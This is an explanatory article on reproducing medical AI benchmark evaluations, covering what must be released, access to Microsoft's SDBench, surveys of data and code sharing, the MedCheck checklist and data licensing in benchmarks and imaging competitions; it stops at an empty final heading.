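# Open release of data, code and baselines in medical AI evaluation

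## What must be released before others can repeat a medical AI evaluation?

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare how well models do a clinical task, such as reading a chest X-ray or naming a disease from a case history. Each model's answers are compared with the reference answers to produce a score, usually a percentage. Developers quote these scores when they announce a system, and journalists repeat them.

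Readers cannot check a benchmark score without the material used to produce it, so what they can check depends on how much of that material the benchmark's makers have released.

### Rerunning, confirming and extending

In the narrowest sense, repeating an evaluation means that another team uses the same data and code to try to get the same score. A benchmark is reproducible if that team succeeds within the stated uncertainty. *Reproducibility of prediction models in health services research* (Belbasis and Panagiotou, 2022) describes a similar standard, computational reproducibility, which requires the software, the full and properly documented source code, and the original data. The paper adds that, ideally, users should also be able to change the settings and see whether the result holds.

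A second team may instead want to know whether the finding holds on new data, for example whether a model that beat another on X-rays from a Boston hospital also does so on X-rays from Nairobi. The team does not need the original images for this, but it does need a detailed description of the method: which patients to include, how the experts settled the reference answers, and what counts as correct.

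The third aim is extension, which means that others can add new models, cases or tasks without rebuilding the benchmark. Developers replace their models within months, so if only a benchmark's makers can run it, its results soon apply to systems that few people still use.

A change in score means something different on a rerun than on new cases. Suppose a model gets 80% of 304 cases right. On a rerun the cases are identical, so the score can change only if a model or the software behaves differently. On 304 new cases of equal difficulty, the score also depends on which cases happen to be drawn. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 304), or about 2.3 percentage points, so 19 times in 20 the new score should fall within about 4.5 points of the model's true rate. With 56 cases the margin is about 10.5 points. An eight-point drop on 56 new cases is therefore unremarkable, but the same drop on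 a rerun would be a reason to check the prompts and software versions.

### The parts of a full release

A release that serves all three aims has twelve parts: the cases, the reference answers, the splits, the preprocessing, the prompts, the harness, the metric, the grader model with its settings, the baseline outputs, the software environment, the licence and the documentation. Several recent benchmarks lack one or more of these parts and illustrate the problems this causes.

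Others need the cases to repeat an evaluation, and if only some are released, they cannot reproduce results computed on the full set. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026) concerns AI agents that carry out virtual trial protocols on clinical databases. Its developers plan to publish 55 tasks based on published studies once the Mayo Clinic approves, but they will withhold another 35 that they built from internal forms. The reported estimates cover all 90 tasks, so outsiders will be able to compute a figure for the 55 but not recompute the published estimates.

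Nobody can score a model without the reference answers, even if they can run it. ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG Demo*, for example, describes a free sample of 659 heart recordings with no labels.

The test split is the set of cases that researchers reserve for scoring and keep out of training. If they do not publish a list of these cases, another team may unknowingly train on test patients and report an inflated score. Researchers must also disclose whether they saw the test labels while developing their method, because readers cannot learn this from the files. *Safe to Stop* (2026), a study of when a diagnostic agent should stop ordering tests, divided 1,834 emergency visits into 1,100 for development, 367 for calibration and 367 for evaluation, with no patient in more than one group. The researchers still labelled the work exploratory because they had accessed the calibration and evaluation labels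 while developing earlier versions of the method.

Preprocessing turns raw records into something a model can take in. For studies that predict the time to an event such as death from hospital records, *SurvBench* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2025) names inconsistent preprocessing as a severe constraint on reproducibility and provides an open pipeline for three critical-care databases to address it. Small details can cause such inconsistency. In the heart recordings, two of the twelve leads (the channels of an ECG) come in the reverse of their usual order, and 14 of the 659 records have missing values or flat signals. A team that assumes the usual order feeds its model the wrong channels and gets no error message. Teams also score different sets of records if some drop the 14 bad ones and others keep them. Documentation is needed to record details like these, which an outsider would not guess.

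The evaluation harness is the code that feeds cases to a model, reads its answers and computes the score. Together, the harness and the prompts determine what the model sees. *MDIA* (2026) reports a multi-agent system's results on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 samples, and describes every metric as reproducible. The analysis results are published, but the prompts, the engine that runs the agents, the harness and the grading transcripts are available only on request, so a rerun depends on getting a reply. The software environment is also needed, because the same code may crash or give a slightly different score with other library versions.

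The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. Many benchmarks with free-text answers now use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers. The grader's exact version, prompt and settings are therefore part of the metric. The MDIA developers kept transcripts from two graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a dated version of GPT-5.4. If a release named only "GPT" as its grader, others would not know which version to use. Even a well-specified grader can change or become unavailable when its provider changes the service.

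A baseline is a published result from a known model or method, against which researchers compare later results. They need the baseline's answer to each case, not just its average score, to see which cases it got wrong or to run a paired significance test. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) compares two system configurations on 261 synthetic cases, 254 of which both completed. The paper lists the seven cases that dropped out and explains why, which many papers do not do. But the released archive lacks the full case-level outputs and a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would show whether the released files match the ones evaluated. The paper acknowledges that these omissions limit any reconstruction of its statistics.

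A licence is the rights holder's public statement of what anyone may do with data or code. Without one, a team can have the files without knowing whether it may use them. *Open-Patients*, a collection from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), merges several sources, some of which specify no licence. NCBI assumed that those sources were available for public use, and everyone who builds on the collection relies on the same assumption.

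A fuller release is feasible when the data are already public. Toolome's *TabBioMed* entry describes a November 2026 benchmark of 94 public biomedical datasets that comes with fixed splits, preprocessing code, results for 23 models, a live leaderboard and a tool that downloads and verifies the data.

### Why medicine is harder

Most medical data are not public, and the first reason is patient privacy. Hospitals must remove or alter details that could identify patients, a step called de-identification, before they share records, and many holders still treat the de-identified records as sensitive. PhysioNet, the archive that distributes the widely used MIMIC hospital records, also treats anything researchers derive from MIMIC as sensitive and says they should share it on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source. This may be partly why evaluations often avoid real records. Stanford HAI's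 *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025) cites a JAMA article that found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models in healthcare used health record data.

The second difficulty is that expert labels, such as reference diagnoses, take clinicians' time. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries on HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, according to the OpenAI Forum's *Introducing HealthBench*. Twelve physicians graded 840 model outputs for MedVAL-Bench, which PhysioNet hosts. If a benchmark's developers withhold such labels, few other teams have the resources to reproduce them.

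Journal copyright can also limit what researchers release. Medical journals publish excellent diagnostic cases with their answers, but the publishers own them. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* asks researchers to choose a tier of transparency: complete code and data, code with synthetic data, code alone, or nothing. On one completed copy, the researchers noted beside the top tier that copyright prevents them from redistributing cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), though readers can download them.

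Hospital contracts add a fourth layer. A data use agreement is a contract that a user signs before receiving data, and it usually forbids sharing and re-identification (linking the data back to a particular person). Belbasis and Panagiotou point out that such agreements often prevent one research group from passing data to another, even if the researchers want to. The restrictions can extend well beyond patient records, as in the Mayo Clinic case, where they also cover data dictionaries, blank intake forms and analysts' notebooks.

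### SDBench: one benchmark with three kinds of access

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) presents all four difficulties. It tests whether a model can work through a case step by step, choosing questions and tests as a doctor would. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that their own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), reached 85.5% accuracy at its best setting, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9%. Outsiders could not check any of this at the time. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) thanked the NEJM's publisher for permission to use its cases and stated that the benchmark was not then publicly available. *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, and the code and data now have a public page, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues).

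Each case has three roles. One is the diagnostic agent, which is the system under test. It starts with a summary of two or three sentences, and on each turn it may ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once.

In the 2025 version, the gatekeeper was OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the whole case file, including the final diagnosis. Under rules that physicians devised, it gives out only what a clinician could legitimately learn from each question or test, and it refuses vague requests. At first it replied "Not Available" when the published article lacked a result, but this showed the agent that it had left the expected path. The team therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none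 had leaked the diagnosis.

The judge compares the final diagnosis with the published one and gives it 1 to 5 points. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's management would stay largely the same. The judge in 2025 was another OpenAI model, o3. Its agreement with physicians, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.70 on 56 diagnoses from the orchestrator and 0.87 on 56 from humans. A separate calculation prices the work-up at $300 per physician visit plus each test's price on a US health system's 2023 list. A language model matches the tests to billing codes, and where no code fits, a language model estimates the price.

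SDBench's scoring rule includes several language models besides the one under test, and a rerun needs all of them. The release is good in this respect, because the project page links to prompts and code for the gatekeeper, the judge and a simple baseline agent. Users who can pay for the model calls can extend the benchmark by changing the model in one role while keeping the other two fixed. The cases, however, come from three sources on very different terms.

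The main source is the NEJM's *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*. The 2025 study used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 and held out the latest 56 as a hidden test set. Users must license this dataset from the journal. The second source is MIMIC, whose de-identified hospital records give cases closer in form to discharge summaries. Users need PhysioNet credentials, training and a signed data use agreement. The third source, included in the repository as the default, is a set of five invented cases in the NEJM style that need no permission. Microsoft offers them for development and testing and warns against using them to report diagnostic performance; with only five cases, one lucky guess raises the score by 20 percentage points.

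The results that accompanied the *Science* paper cover the first two sources. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 journal cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On the emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. How many of these results readers can check depends on which materials they can access.

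| Reader's access | What the reader can run | What the reader can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | The full loop on five synthetic cases, with any model | Whether the code works as described; the prompts, the cut-off at 4 and the costing method | Every reported accuracy and cost |
| PhysioNet credentials | The loop on the hospital-record cases | Baseline agents' scores on those cases; the 80%, given the orchestrator's code | All journal-case results; the physicians' 47% |
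| NEJM licence | The loop on the journal cases | Baseline agents' scores on those cases; the 83%, given the orchestrator's code | All emergency results; the physicians' 36% and 22% |

The project page of Nori and colleagues has no link to the code for their orchestrator, MAI-DxO. The 2025 paper describes it as one model playing five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and another who argues against the leading diagnosis. A team could write its own version from that description, but if the copy scored only 75%, nobody could tell whether the original claim was too high or the copy was worse.

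The comparison with physicians, which made the news, is even harder to check. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) led with a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The 2025 figure was four times, in a comparison with physicians who were not allowed to look anything up. In that first study, the physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the main chart showed the AI systems' results on all 304. The systems tended to do better on the 56. To redo the comparison on the same cases, a reader needs the physicians' answers case by case, which are not on the project page. The alternative is to recruit new physicians, but the first group's 764 diagnoses took an average of 11.8 minutes each, or about 150 hours in total.

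*DiagTrace* (2026) is more open than SDBench because its 225 cases come from case reports in PMC, a free archive of medical papers, and need no journal licence. But it tests a different skill, since its clinician agent receives the final diagnosis at the start and is scored on how well it reconstructs the path to it. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) compares SDBench with three other benchmarks built wholly or partly on case reports. It finds that only SDBench scores the cost of tests and includes physicians, so none of the others is a ready substitute for testing Microsoft's claims.

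Partial access does allow a check on the method. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used MIMIC records to test whether text written after the diagnosis was known makes a case too easy. Such text made cases markedly easier than the structured information available when the patient arrived, and filtering out the name of the disease did not remove the advantage. The researchers also warn that a gatekeeper aware of the diagnosis could word a scan report so that it points to the answer. They used models from the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families and did not test SDBench's o4-mini gatekeeper, so the main evidence on that gatekeeper is still the physicians' review of 508 replies. Researchers with PhysioNet credentials can now look for the same effect by running SDBench's gatekeeper prompts on the hospital cases, but those without credentials have only the five invented patients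 to use.

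## How often are data and code released, and do repeated studies get the same results?

SDBench is unusual in having public prompts and code. In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) searched 2,610 medical AI papers from 2018 to 2024 for signs of public data and code. By their count, 74% of them relied on private data or shared no code.

The rates depend heavily on where a paper appeared. About 60–70% of the 528 papers from three specialist conferences on machine learning in health used public data, compared with 25% of the other 2,082, which came from PubMed, the main index of biomedical journals. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code, and that share barely changed over the period. The share with code links rose at the conferences, but at least 58% of recent papers at one of them, Machine Learning for Healthcare, had none.

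All of these are keyword counts. A program counted a paper as sharing code if its text mentioned the code-hosting sites GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab, and as using public data if it named a well-known dataset such as MIMIC. Wu and colleagues then checked 30 papers by hand. The program and the hand check both put code sharing at 23%, but partly because the program's errors cancelled out. The published error rates imply that it missed two of the seven papers that shared code and wrongly counted two others. It did worse on data, finding public datasets in 33% of the papers when the true figure was 50%. The 74% may therefore be too high, though 30 papers are too few to say by how much.

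Reviews of single topics also find that code is scarce. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) covers papers that generate artificial health records. About 65% used public data, but only 25.5% linked to their code. Only 24.6% did both, so about 40% used public data without linking to their code. Resen, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, found few open-source pipelines among 70 studies, most of which used brain scans. Vazquez, Rojas-García and colleagues (2025), in *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, reviewed 153 studies of cervical cancer from January 2015 to April 2025 and called for further evidence that the models are valid and reproducible. Of the 53 studies that used machine learning without neural networks, only five had tested their model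 on outside data.

Privacy explains much of the missing data, but it rarely explains missing code. In a 2019 editorial, *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, Celi, Citi and colleagues attribute missing code to the balance between the effort of sharing and the reward. Researchers worry that others will find bugs, that the code is untidy, or that users will want help. Sharing may bring more citations, since Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and code received 110% more on average than papers with neither. This is a correlation, though, and well-resourced teams may be more likely both to share and to be cited.

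AI research in general relies much less on private data than medical AI research does. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical AI papers using open datasets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. In the medical sample, private datasets made up roughly 65–75% of dataset use throughout 2018–2024. The two studies counted differently, and the program used in the medical study missed some public datasets, but even the hand-checked public share of 50% is far below 91%.

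### "Available on request"

Many papers state that data and code are available on request. Celi and colleagues, who edited the *PLOS ONE* collection, called such statements the norm and "typically misleading". They cited two earlier studies in support but gave no rate of their own. They also cited a 2011 survey of papers in 50 leading journals, in which fewer than 10% of investigators had made their raw data available.

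Some editors' experience suggests that research teams could have made more of their data and code public from the start. Several teams that had first offered data "upon request" put them in public repositories once the editors asked. Another team could not share its raw dataset for privacy reasons but could release code that let others recreate it.

A request to a researcher also differs from an application to an archive such as PhysioNet, where the conditions are published and access does not depend on one person still answering email. A survey that counts "on request" as sharing will therefore overstate what another team can obtain. For example, MDIA's developers offer their prompts and harness on request, but these should count as unreleased until someone outside the team has received them.

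### Rebuilding 28 studies from one hospital database

Access to the data is often not enough to repeat a study. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the patient groups of 28 studies from the papers' descriptions. All 28 predicted deaths among intensive-care patients using MIMIC, a database that then held more than 50,000 admissions to one Boston hospital. Only three of the studies had public code.

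The team began with 328 studies that had used MIMIC, 27 of which had developed a model to predict mortality. It found nine more in reference lists. It then dropped six that used continuous waveforms or did not report the chosen accuracy measure, and two whose selection rules were too complex to reconstruct. The sample therefore leaves out some of the studies that are hardest to reproduce.

The 28 studies contained 38 experiments. For each experiment, Johnson and colleagues first removed children, invalid records, organ-donor accounts and stays of under four hours. They then applied the paper's criteria and compared the size of the resulting cohort with the published figure. They did not contact the original researchers, because they wanted to know whether the paper alone was enough.

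*Reproducibility in critical care* found that rebuilt cohorts often differed in size from the published ones. Its abstract reports a difference of 25% or more in half of the experiments, but its tables show one that large in 17 of the 38. In the worst case, the published cohort had 10,202 members and the rebuilt one had 21,969. Some of the mismatch may come from small differences between MIMIC-II, which many of the studies had used, and MIMIC-III, which the team used for every rebuilt cohort.

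Seven cohorts matched exactly in size, and none of these matches depended on how the team read the criteria. Three were random samples of a stated size, so the match was automatic. The other four used a fixed, published list of 4,000 cases from a 2012 PhysioNet competition, so the team didn't need to interpret a description.

Many papers did not state the minimum length of stay or whether a patient's second admission counted, and others described their patients ambiguously. "Medical ICU patients" could mean patients physically in that unit or patients under the care of its doctors, and in MIMIC these groups can differ. A rule that excludes "patients missing data" leaves it unclear which data must be present. Johnson and colleagues found a rule requiring at least one heart rate observation much easier to apply.

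Some papers don't state all their rules for selecting patients. One study of deaths within a year of leaving hospital reported a death rate of 3.34%, but when Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the cohort, the rate was 29.75%. They suspect that the original researchers had excluded patients who died in hospital and thought this too obvious to mention.

A reconstructed cohort can be close in size to the original and still not match it. Johnson and colleagues reconstructed one cohort that a PhD thesis had described in full, and called the result one of their most faithful, with 10,696 members against the published 10,066. But the reported death rate was 17.0% for the original and 6.35% for the reconstruction, so the two differed in either their patients or their definition of the outcome.

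These mismatches also weaken the paper's most striking result. Johnson and colleagues trained two standard models on each rebuilt cohort, using simple measurements and no tuning: logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Logistic regression equalled or beat the best published score in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. These figures match 14 and 18 of the 22 experiments on deaths in hospital.

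The more elaborate published models' apparent gain was very small, but it may be understated, because a rebuilt cohort with twice as many patients may also include more whose outcomes are easy to predict. The four experiments on the fixed 2012 set allow a fairer comparison, and the simple models do less well there. Gradient boosting scored 0.846, against published scores of 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and beat only the lowest of the four. This comparison is still inexact, since the teams may have used different measurements and splits. Many of the 28 studies also used mortality prediction only as a quick check on a method built for another purpose.

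Johnson and colleagues did not rerun any of the published models, so their study cannot show which published scores were wrong. It is strong evidence, however, that written criteria are a poor substitute for code or a list of patients.

### Does released code work?

Johnson and colleagues concluded that open code is the simplest way to make a study repeatable. One objection is that much released code is unusable. Wu and colleagues did not run the code they found links to, and they treat their count of links as an upper limit because the code may be incomplete, broken or unrelated to the paper's method. Celi and colleagues required code for every paper in their collection but did not try to run it either, and they thought running it was too much to ask of overstretched referees.

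*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* draws on an earlier study by Gundersen and colleagues that reran AI papers in general, not medical ones. Reruns succeeded for six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but for only five of fifteen that shared data alone. This suggests that releasing code usually helps, but the sample is tiny. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time.

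*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* nevertheless applies those two success rates, 86% and 33%, to a decade of AI papers, so its estimate of rising reproducibility is a projection from what researchers released. Medical code may fail more often than these rates imply because hospital records need more preparation than most AI datasets.

Readers can use released code to settle questions that a paper leaves open, even if the code no longer runs. For example, a database query shows whether "medical ICU" meant a place or a team of doctors. Sharing code also carries a risk, because other teams may copy its mistakes. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that many later studies reuse preprocessing code that may never have been rigorously audited.

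### MedCheck: scoring the benchmarks themselves

Most of these counts concern papers about models, but Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, examined 56 benchmarks for medical language models, all published between 2018 and 2025. They scored each benchmark on MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria in five phases. A benchmark gets 0 points for failing a criterion, 1 for partly meeting it and 2 for fully meeting it.

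| Phase | Criteria | Average score | Example finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 74.5% | Half followed no medical standard for terms or codes |
| Dataset construction | 11 | 74.7% | 7% both looked for contamination and dealt with it |
| Technical implementation | 8 | 52.1% | Three benchmarks had a clear test of whether models cope with altered inputs |
| Validity | 6 | 49.1% | One benchmark had data on whether its scores track clinical performance |
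| Documentation, openness and governance | 9 | 66.2% | 80% had no clear maintenance plan |

Chen and colleagues report that 55 of the 56 benchmarks give public access to their materials. This is far above the sharing rates for medical AI papers because of how they chose the sample. They removed benchmarks without public data or code while narrowing 482 candidate publications to 85, then picked the final 56 mainly for citations, leading venues or unusual tasks. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often developers release a benchmark. The other openness results are more useful because they show what even accessible and prominent benchmarks lack: 22 had no stated usage licence, and 35 had no public channel for feedback.

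According to the paper's main text, 49 of the 56 benchmarks fail to address contamination, the presence of test cases or answers in a model's training data. According to the appendix, 45% never mention the problem, 48% check for it but don't deal with what they find, and 7% check for it and deal with what they find. The 49 must therefore include many benchmarks whose developers did check.

An earlier version may explain the mismatch. In a preprint with the same title, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 53 benchmarks but reported the same 49 failures on contamination. Eight other failure counts are also identical in the two versions. Either the three added benchmarks passed all nine items, or the researchers changed the total without updating the counts. The second is more likely, because the main text's 50 failures on altered inputs would leave six of the 56 benchmarks that test for them,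 while the appendix finds only three, which fits the old total of 53. Either way, very few benchmarks both check for contamination and act on it.

MedCheck's scores mostly measure reporting. GPT-4o proposed scores from each benchmark's paper and documentation, and human reviewers checked and adjusted them. The reviewers gave a 0 where information was missing and chose the lower score where it was vague. Two criteria are whether the evaluation tool is easy to install and whether the documentation supports reproducibility, but the scoring protocol did not require anyone to install the tool or rerun a baseline.

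Three of the reviewers independently scored the same five benchmarks and applied the criteria consistently, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.78. This agreement does not show that the documents they read were accurate.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks with higher MedCheck scores better predict clinical ability. They took three benchmarks, with scores of 0.83, 0.55 and 0.35, and compared three models' results on each with their results on 100 cases from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge. Results on the highest-scoring benchmark correlated most closely with the *JAMA* results, at 0.995, against 0.946 and 0.932 for the others. But each correlation is based on only three models, and the link between MedCheck scores and these correlations was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). The test also examined whether a benchmark predicts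 performance elsewhere, which is different from whether a second team would get the same score.

A low MedCheck score is more informative about reproducibility than a high one. If a benchmark's documentation leaves out the software environment, another team will probably struggle to rerun it. Complete documentation makes a rerun easier, but the team still has to run the benchmark to find out whether it gets the same results.

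## What do data licences let a benchmark's users do?

Many of the benchmarks that MedCheck's reviewers scored had no stated licence. Copyright owners keep all rights by default, so users of such a benchmark may have no right to copy, change or share the cases. A licence solves this only if whoever grants it holds the rights, and a single benchmark can have several rights holders.

### Who holds the rights in a benchmark

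A chest X-ray benchmark may include images, radiologists' labels and code for scoring models. The hospital usually controls the images. The radiologists or their employers may hold rights in the labels. The team that gathered and organised the cases may have rights in the database, and the programmers or their employers hold the copyright in the code.

Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the most familiar public licences, explains that copyright covers the contents of a database only if they are creative enough, and never covers facts. A doctor's written case history would normally qualify, but the label "pneumonia" probably would not. A routine X-ray is harder to classify because countries set different thresholds for originality. Copyright can also cover how the maker selected and arranged the contents, even if the contents are facts.

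The European Union also has a database right, which protects the maker's investment rather than originality. Under this right, others need permission to extract or reuse a substantial part of a database. Only a few countries outside the EU, such as South Korea and Mexico, have an equivalent. If a German university spends heavily on assembling 50,000 diagnostic labels, a team in Berlin may need permission to reuse them, while a team in Boston does not.

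Creative Commons advises database makers to get permission from the contents' authors before applying a licence, or to mark clearly what the licence doesn't cover. A team that writes questions about a journal's case reports can license its questions but not the case reports.

### Licences, patient consent and data use agreements

Patients do not usually own the copyright in their scans, but they do have privacy rights. CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, does not license privacy rights. A hospital therefore cannot use a licence to make up for missing consent, which is the patient's permission for particular uses of a record. If patients agreed only to research inside one hospital, a Creative Commons label on the files would not widen that permission. In some circumstances, an ethics committee can waive the need for consent.

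A data use agreement binds only the user who signs it, whereas a licence offers everyone the same terms without a signature. A hospital can write almost any condition into an agreement, such as a list of approved staff or a date for deleting the files.

Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. The owner can stop distributing a dataset at any time, but people who already have a copy keep their permission as long as they follow the terms. Someone who breaks the terms loses permission automatically and regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

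A dataset can come with both a licence and a separate set of rules. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark for AI agents that work through complete scans and pathology slides. Two of its datasets come from The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), which releases them under Creative Commons licences and also forbids users to try to identify or contact patients. The licences and the rules are compatible because the licences give no rights over patients' privacy. An agreement that forbids redistribution would contradict a licence that allows it, and users would not know which to follow.

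### What the Creative Commons terms allow

Creative Commons builds its six licences from four terms: attribution (BY), non-commercial (NC), share-alike (SA) and no-derivatives (ND). All six require attribution. CC BY-NC-SA, for example, requires users to give credit, keep to non-commercial purposes and put the same licence on any adaptation they share. An adaptation is a new work based on the licensed work but original enough to have its own copyright. Creative Commons also offers CC0, which owners can use to waive their rights as far as the law allows.

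A licence's terms apply only where a use needs the owner's permission, so the user can ignore them if an exception to copyright, such as fair use in the United States, covers the use. The table shows what each term means for three common uses when no exception applies.

| Term | Testing a commercial model | Adding labels | Redistributing a subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Allowed; the tester owes credit only on sharing the cases | Allowed, with credit and a note of any changes to shared cases | Allowed, with credit and a link to the licence |
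| Non-commercial | Allowed only if the main purpose is non-commercial, even if the tester shares nothing | Non-commercial purposes only | Non-commercial purposes only |
| Share-alike | No extra condition | A shared adaptation must carry the same licence | The cases keep their licence; a new database that contains a substantial part may need the same one |
| No-derivatives | Allowed, even with private changes to the cases | Nobody may share adapted cases; a separate file of labels is safer | Unaltered cases only; the database right can block a substantial part |

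The non-commercial term causes the most doubt. The licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, this depends on the use, not the kind of user. By that reading, a university team may test a company's model for a published comparison, and a company's researchers may be able to do the same. A company that runs the test to decide whether its product is ready to sell, or to quote the score to buyers, has a much weaker case. Keeping the results private would not help, because the term also covers private copying.

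Under the no-derivatives term in version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, anyone may adapt the material privately but may not share the adaptation. A team could therefore crop and enhance a set of scans for its own test but could not publish the altered scans. It could still publish its preprocessing script, which another team with the original scans could run to get the same inputs. Merely converting files to another format does not count as an adaptation.

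New labels are easiest to share in a separate file that lists each image's identifier and its label, because the file contains no images. A team that draws tumour outlines onto the scans and republishes the marked scans has copied the originals and may also have adapted them.

Most public guidance on AI and these licences concerns training. Creative Commons explains in its primer that the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives terms take effect only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation. It advises developers who want to take no legal risk to leave no-derivatives works out of their training data. The primer does not discuss testing. Testing looks simpler because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so nobody has to decide whether the model has become an adaptation of the cases. The terms of a benchmark with both a training set and a test split may therefore be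 clear for testing but doubtful for training.

The terms of CC BY also depend on its version. If a use involves only the database right and not copyright, users have to meet the licence conditions under version 4.0 but not under version 3.0. One of the two TCIA datasets in MEDFLOW-BENCH carries CC BY 3.0 and the other CC BY 4.0, so "CC BY" alone would be an incomplete record of the terms.

Creative Commons recommends against non-commercial and no-derivatives terms for scientific databases. It suggests that data publishers consider CC0, which removes users' uncertainty about whether their use is permitted.

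### Why software licences fit data badly

Some benchmark makers put a single software licence, such as MIT or the GNU General Public License (GPL), on everything they release. These licences suit the evaluation harness, but it is unclear how some of their terms would apply to data. The GPL, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a compiled program to offer its source code too, and a set of X-rays has no source code. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, also warn that software licences may not cover database rights, which would leave users in Europe with only part of the permission they need.

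Licences written for data can also leave gaps. The Open Database License covers a database but not its individual contents, so the images inside would need a separate licence.

A benchmark usually needs at least two licences, one for the code and one for the cases, and a third if it includes a trained model. MEDFLOW-BENCH's list of terms includes those for VISTA3D, a model that outlines organs and tumours. Its code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its trained weights are for non-commercial research and evaluation only. A company that checked only the code's licence could miss the restriction on the weights.

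### Licensing in 249 imaging competitions

Reinke and colleagues also measured how often such problems occur in competitions where teams submit algorithms or results for the same medical images. Their paper first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised. Researchers often keep using the data as a benchmark after a competition ends, so unclear terms can cause trouble for years.

The study covers 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023, with 458 tasks and 19 types of imaging. (Its methods section gives 241 competitions, but the same number of tasks.) Two people independently reviewed each competition, using its website, design document and publications, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Thirty people took part in the screening.

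One study found that 81% of the datasets were publicly available, often after registration or with the organisers' approval. What users were allowed to do with the data was much less clear, as only 59% of the tasks gave enough detail about their licence and only 41% used an unambiguous one.

Restrictive licences made up 44% of the total and permissive ones 25%. The three Creative Commons licences with a non-commercial term also add up to 44%: CC BY-NC-SA at 18%, CC BY-NC-ND at 15% and CC BY-NC at 11%. The permissive CC BY accounted for another 18%. A custom licence was the most common choice, at 29%, and each user has to read and interpret its terms. Only 40% of the peer-reviewed competitions used the licence that the conference chairs had approved.

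The reviewers then checked 398 tasks with standard or clearly interpretable terms and found at least one fault in 80% of them. A task could have several faults, so the shares below overlap.

| Kind of fault | Share of the 398 tasks | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible but unclear | 43% | Registration under a restrictive licence (33%); a separate data use agreement beside the licence (23%) |
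| Open in name only | 20% | Registration despite an open licence (13%); a licence for data that are no longer available (8%) |
| Possibly non-compliant | 38% | Different licences stated in different places (20%); no licence that the reviewers could find (16%) |

The 80% does not mean that four-fifths of the datasets are unlawful or unusable, because the largest group contains practices that Reinke and colleagues consider formally permissible. They also accept that sensitive medical images may justify registration. A no-derivatives term, which 18% of the tasks had, was also enough to count as a fault. The 38% is a better guide to serious problems, although the choice of tasks is puzzling, because tasks without a findable licence hardly have interpretable terms.

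A legal expert reviewed the categories behind the 38% figure, but the researchers did not examine each case under the law of the country concerned or assess whether the terms were enforceable. They relied on public documents, so some competitions may have had proper agreements that they never published. The newest competitions in the study date from 2023, so the results do not show whether organisers have improved since.

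The most common fault in the 38% would cause trouble even for a careful user. If a competition's data is listed as CC BY on its website and CC BY-NC in its paper, a university could use the data under the stricter licence, but a company would have to ask the organisers which licence applies, and they may be hard to reach if they have changed jobs.

The study also found gaps in the evidence about patients' permission. For 35% of applicable tasks, the documents did not state whether an ethics committee had approved the work. An outside user of those datasets could know the copyright terms but not the basis on which the hospital had shared the scans.

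Reinke and colleagues suggest that conferences require a standard, machine-readable licence when organisers submit a competition. Software could then compare the licence on the download page with the one the conference approved, which should catch many conflicting licence statements.

### Combining sources with different licences

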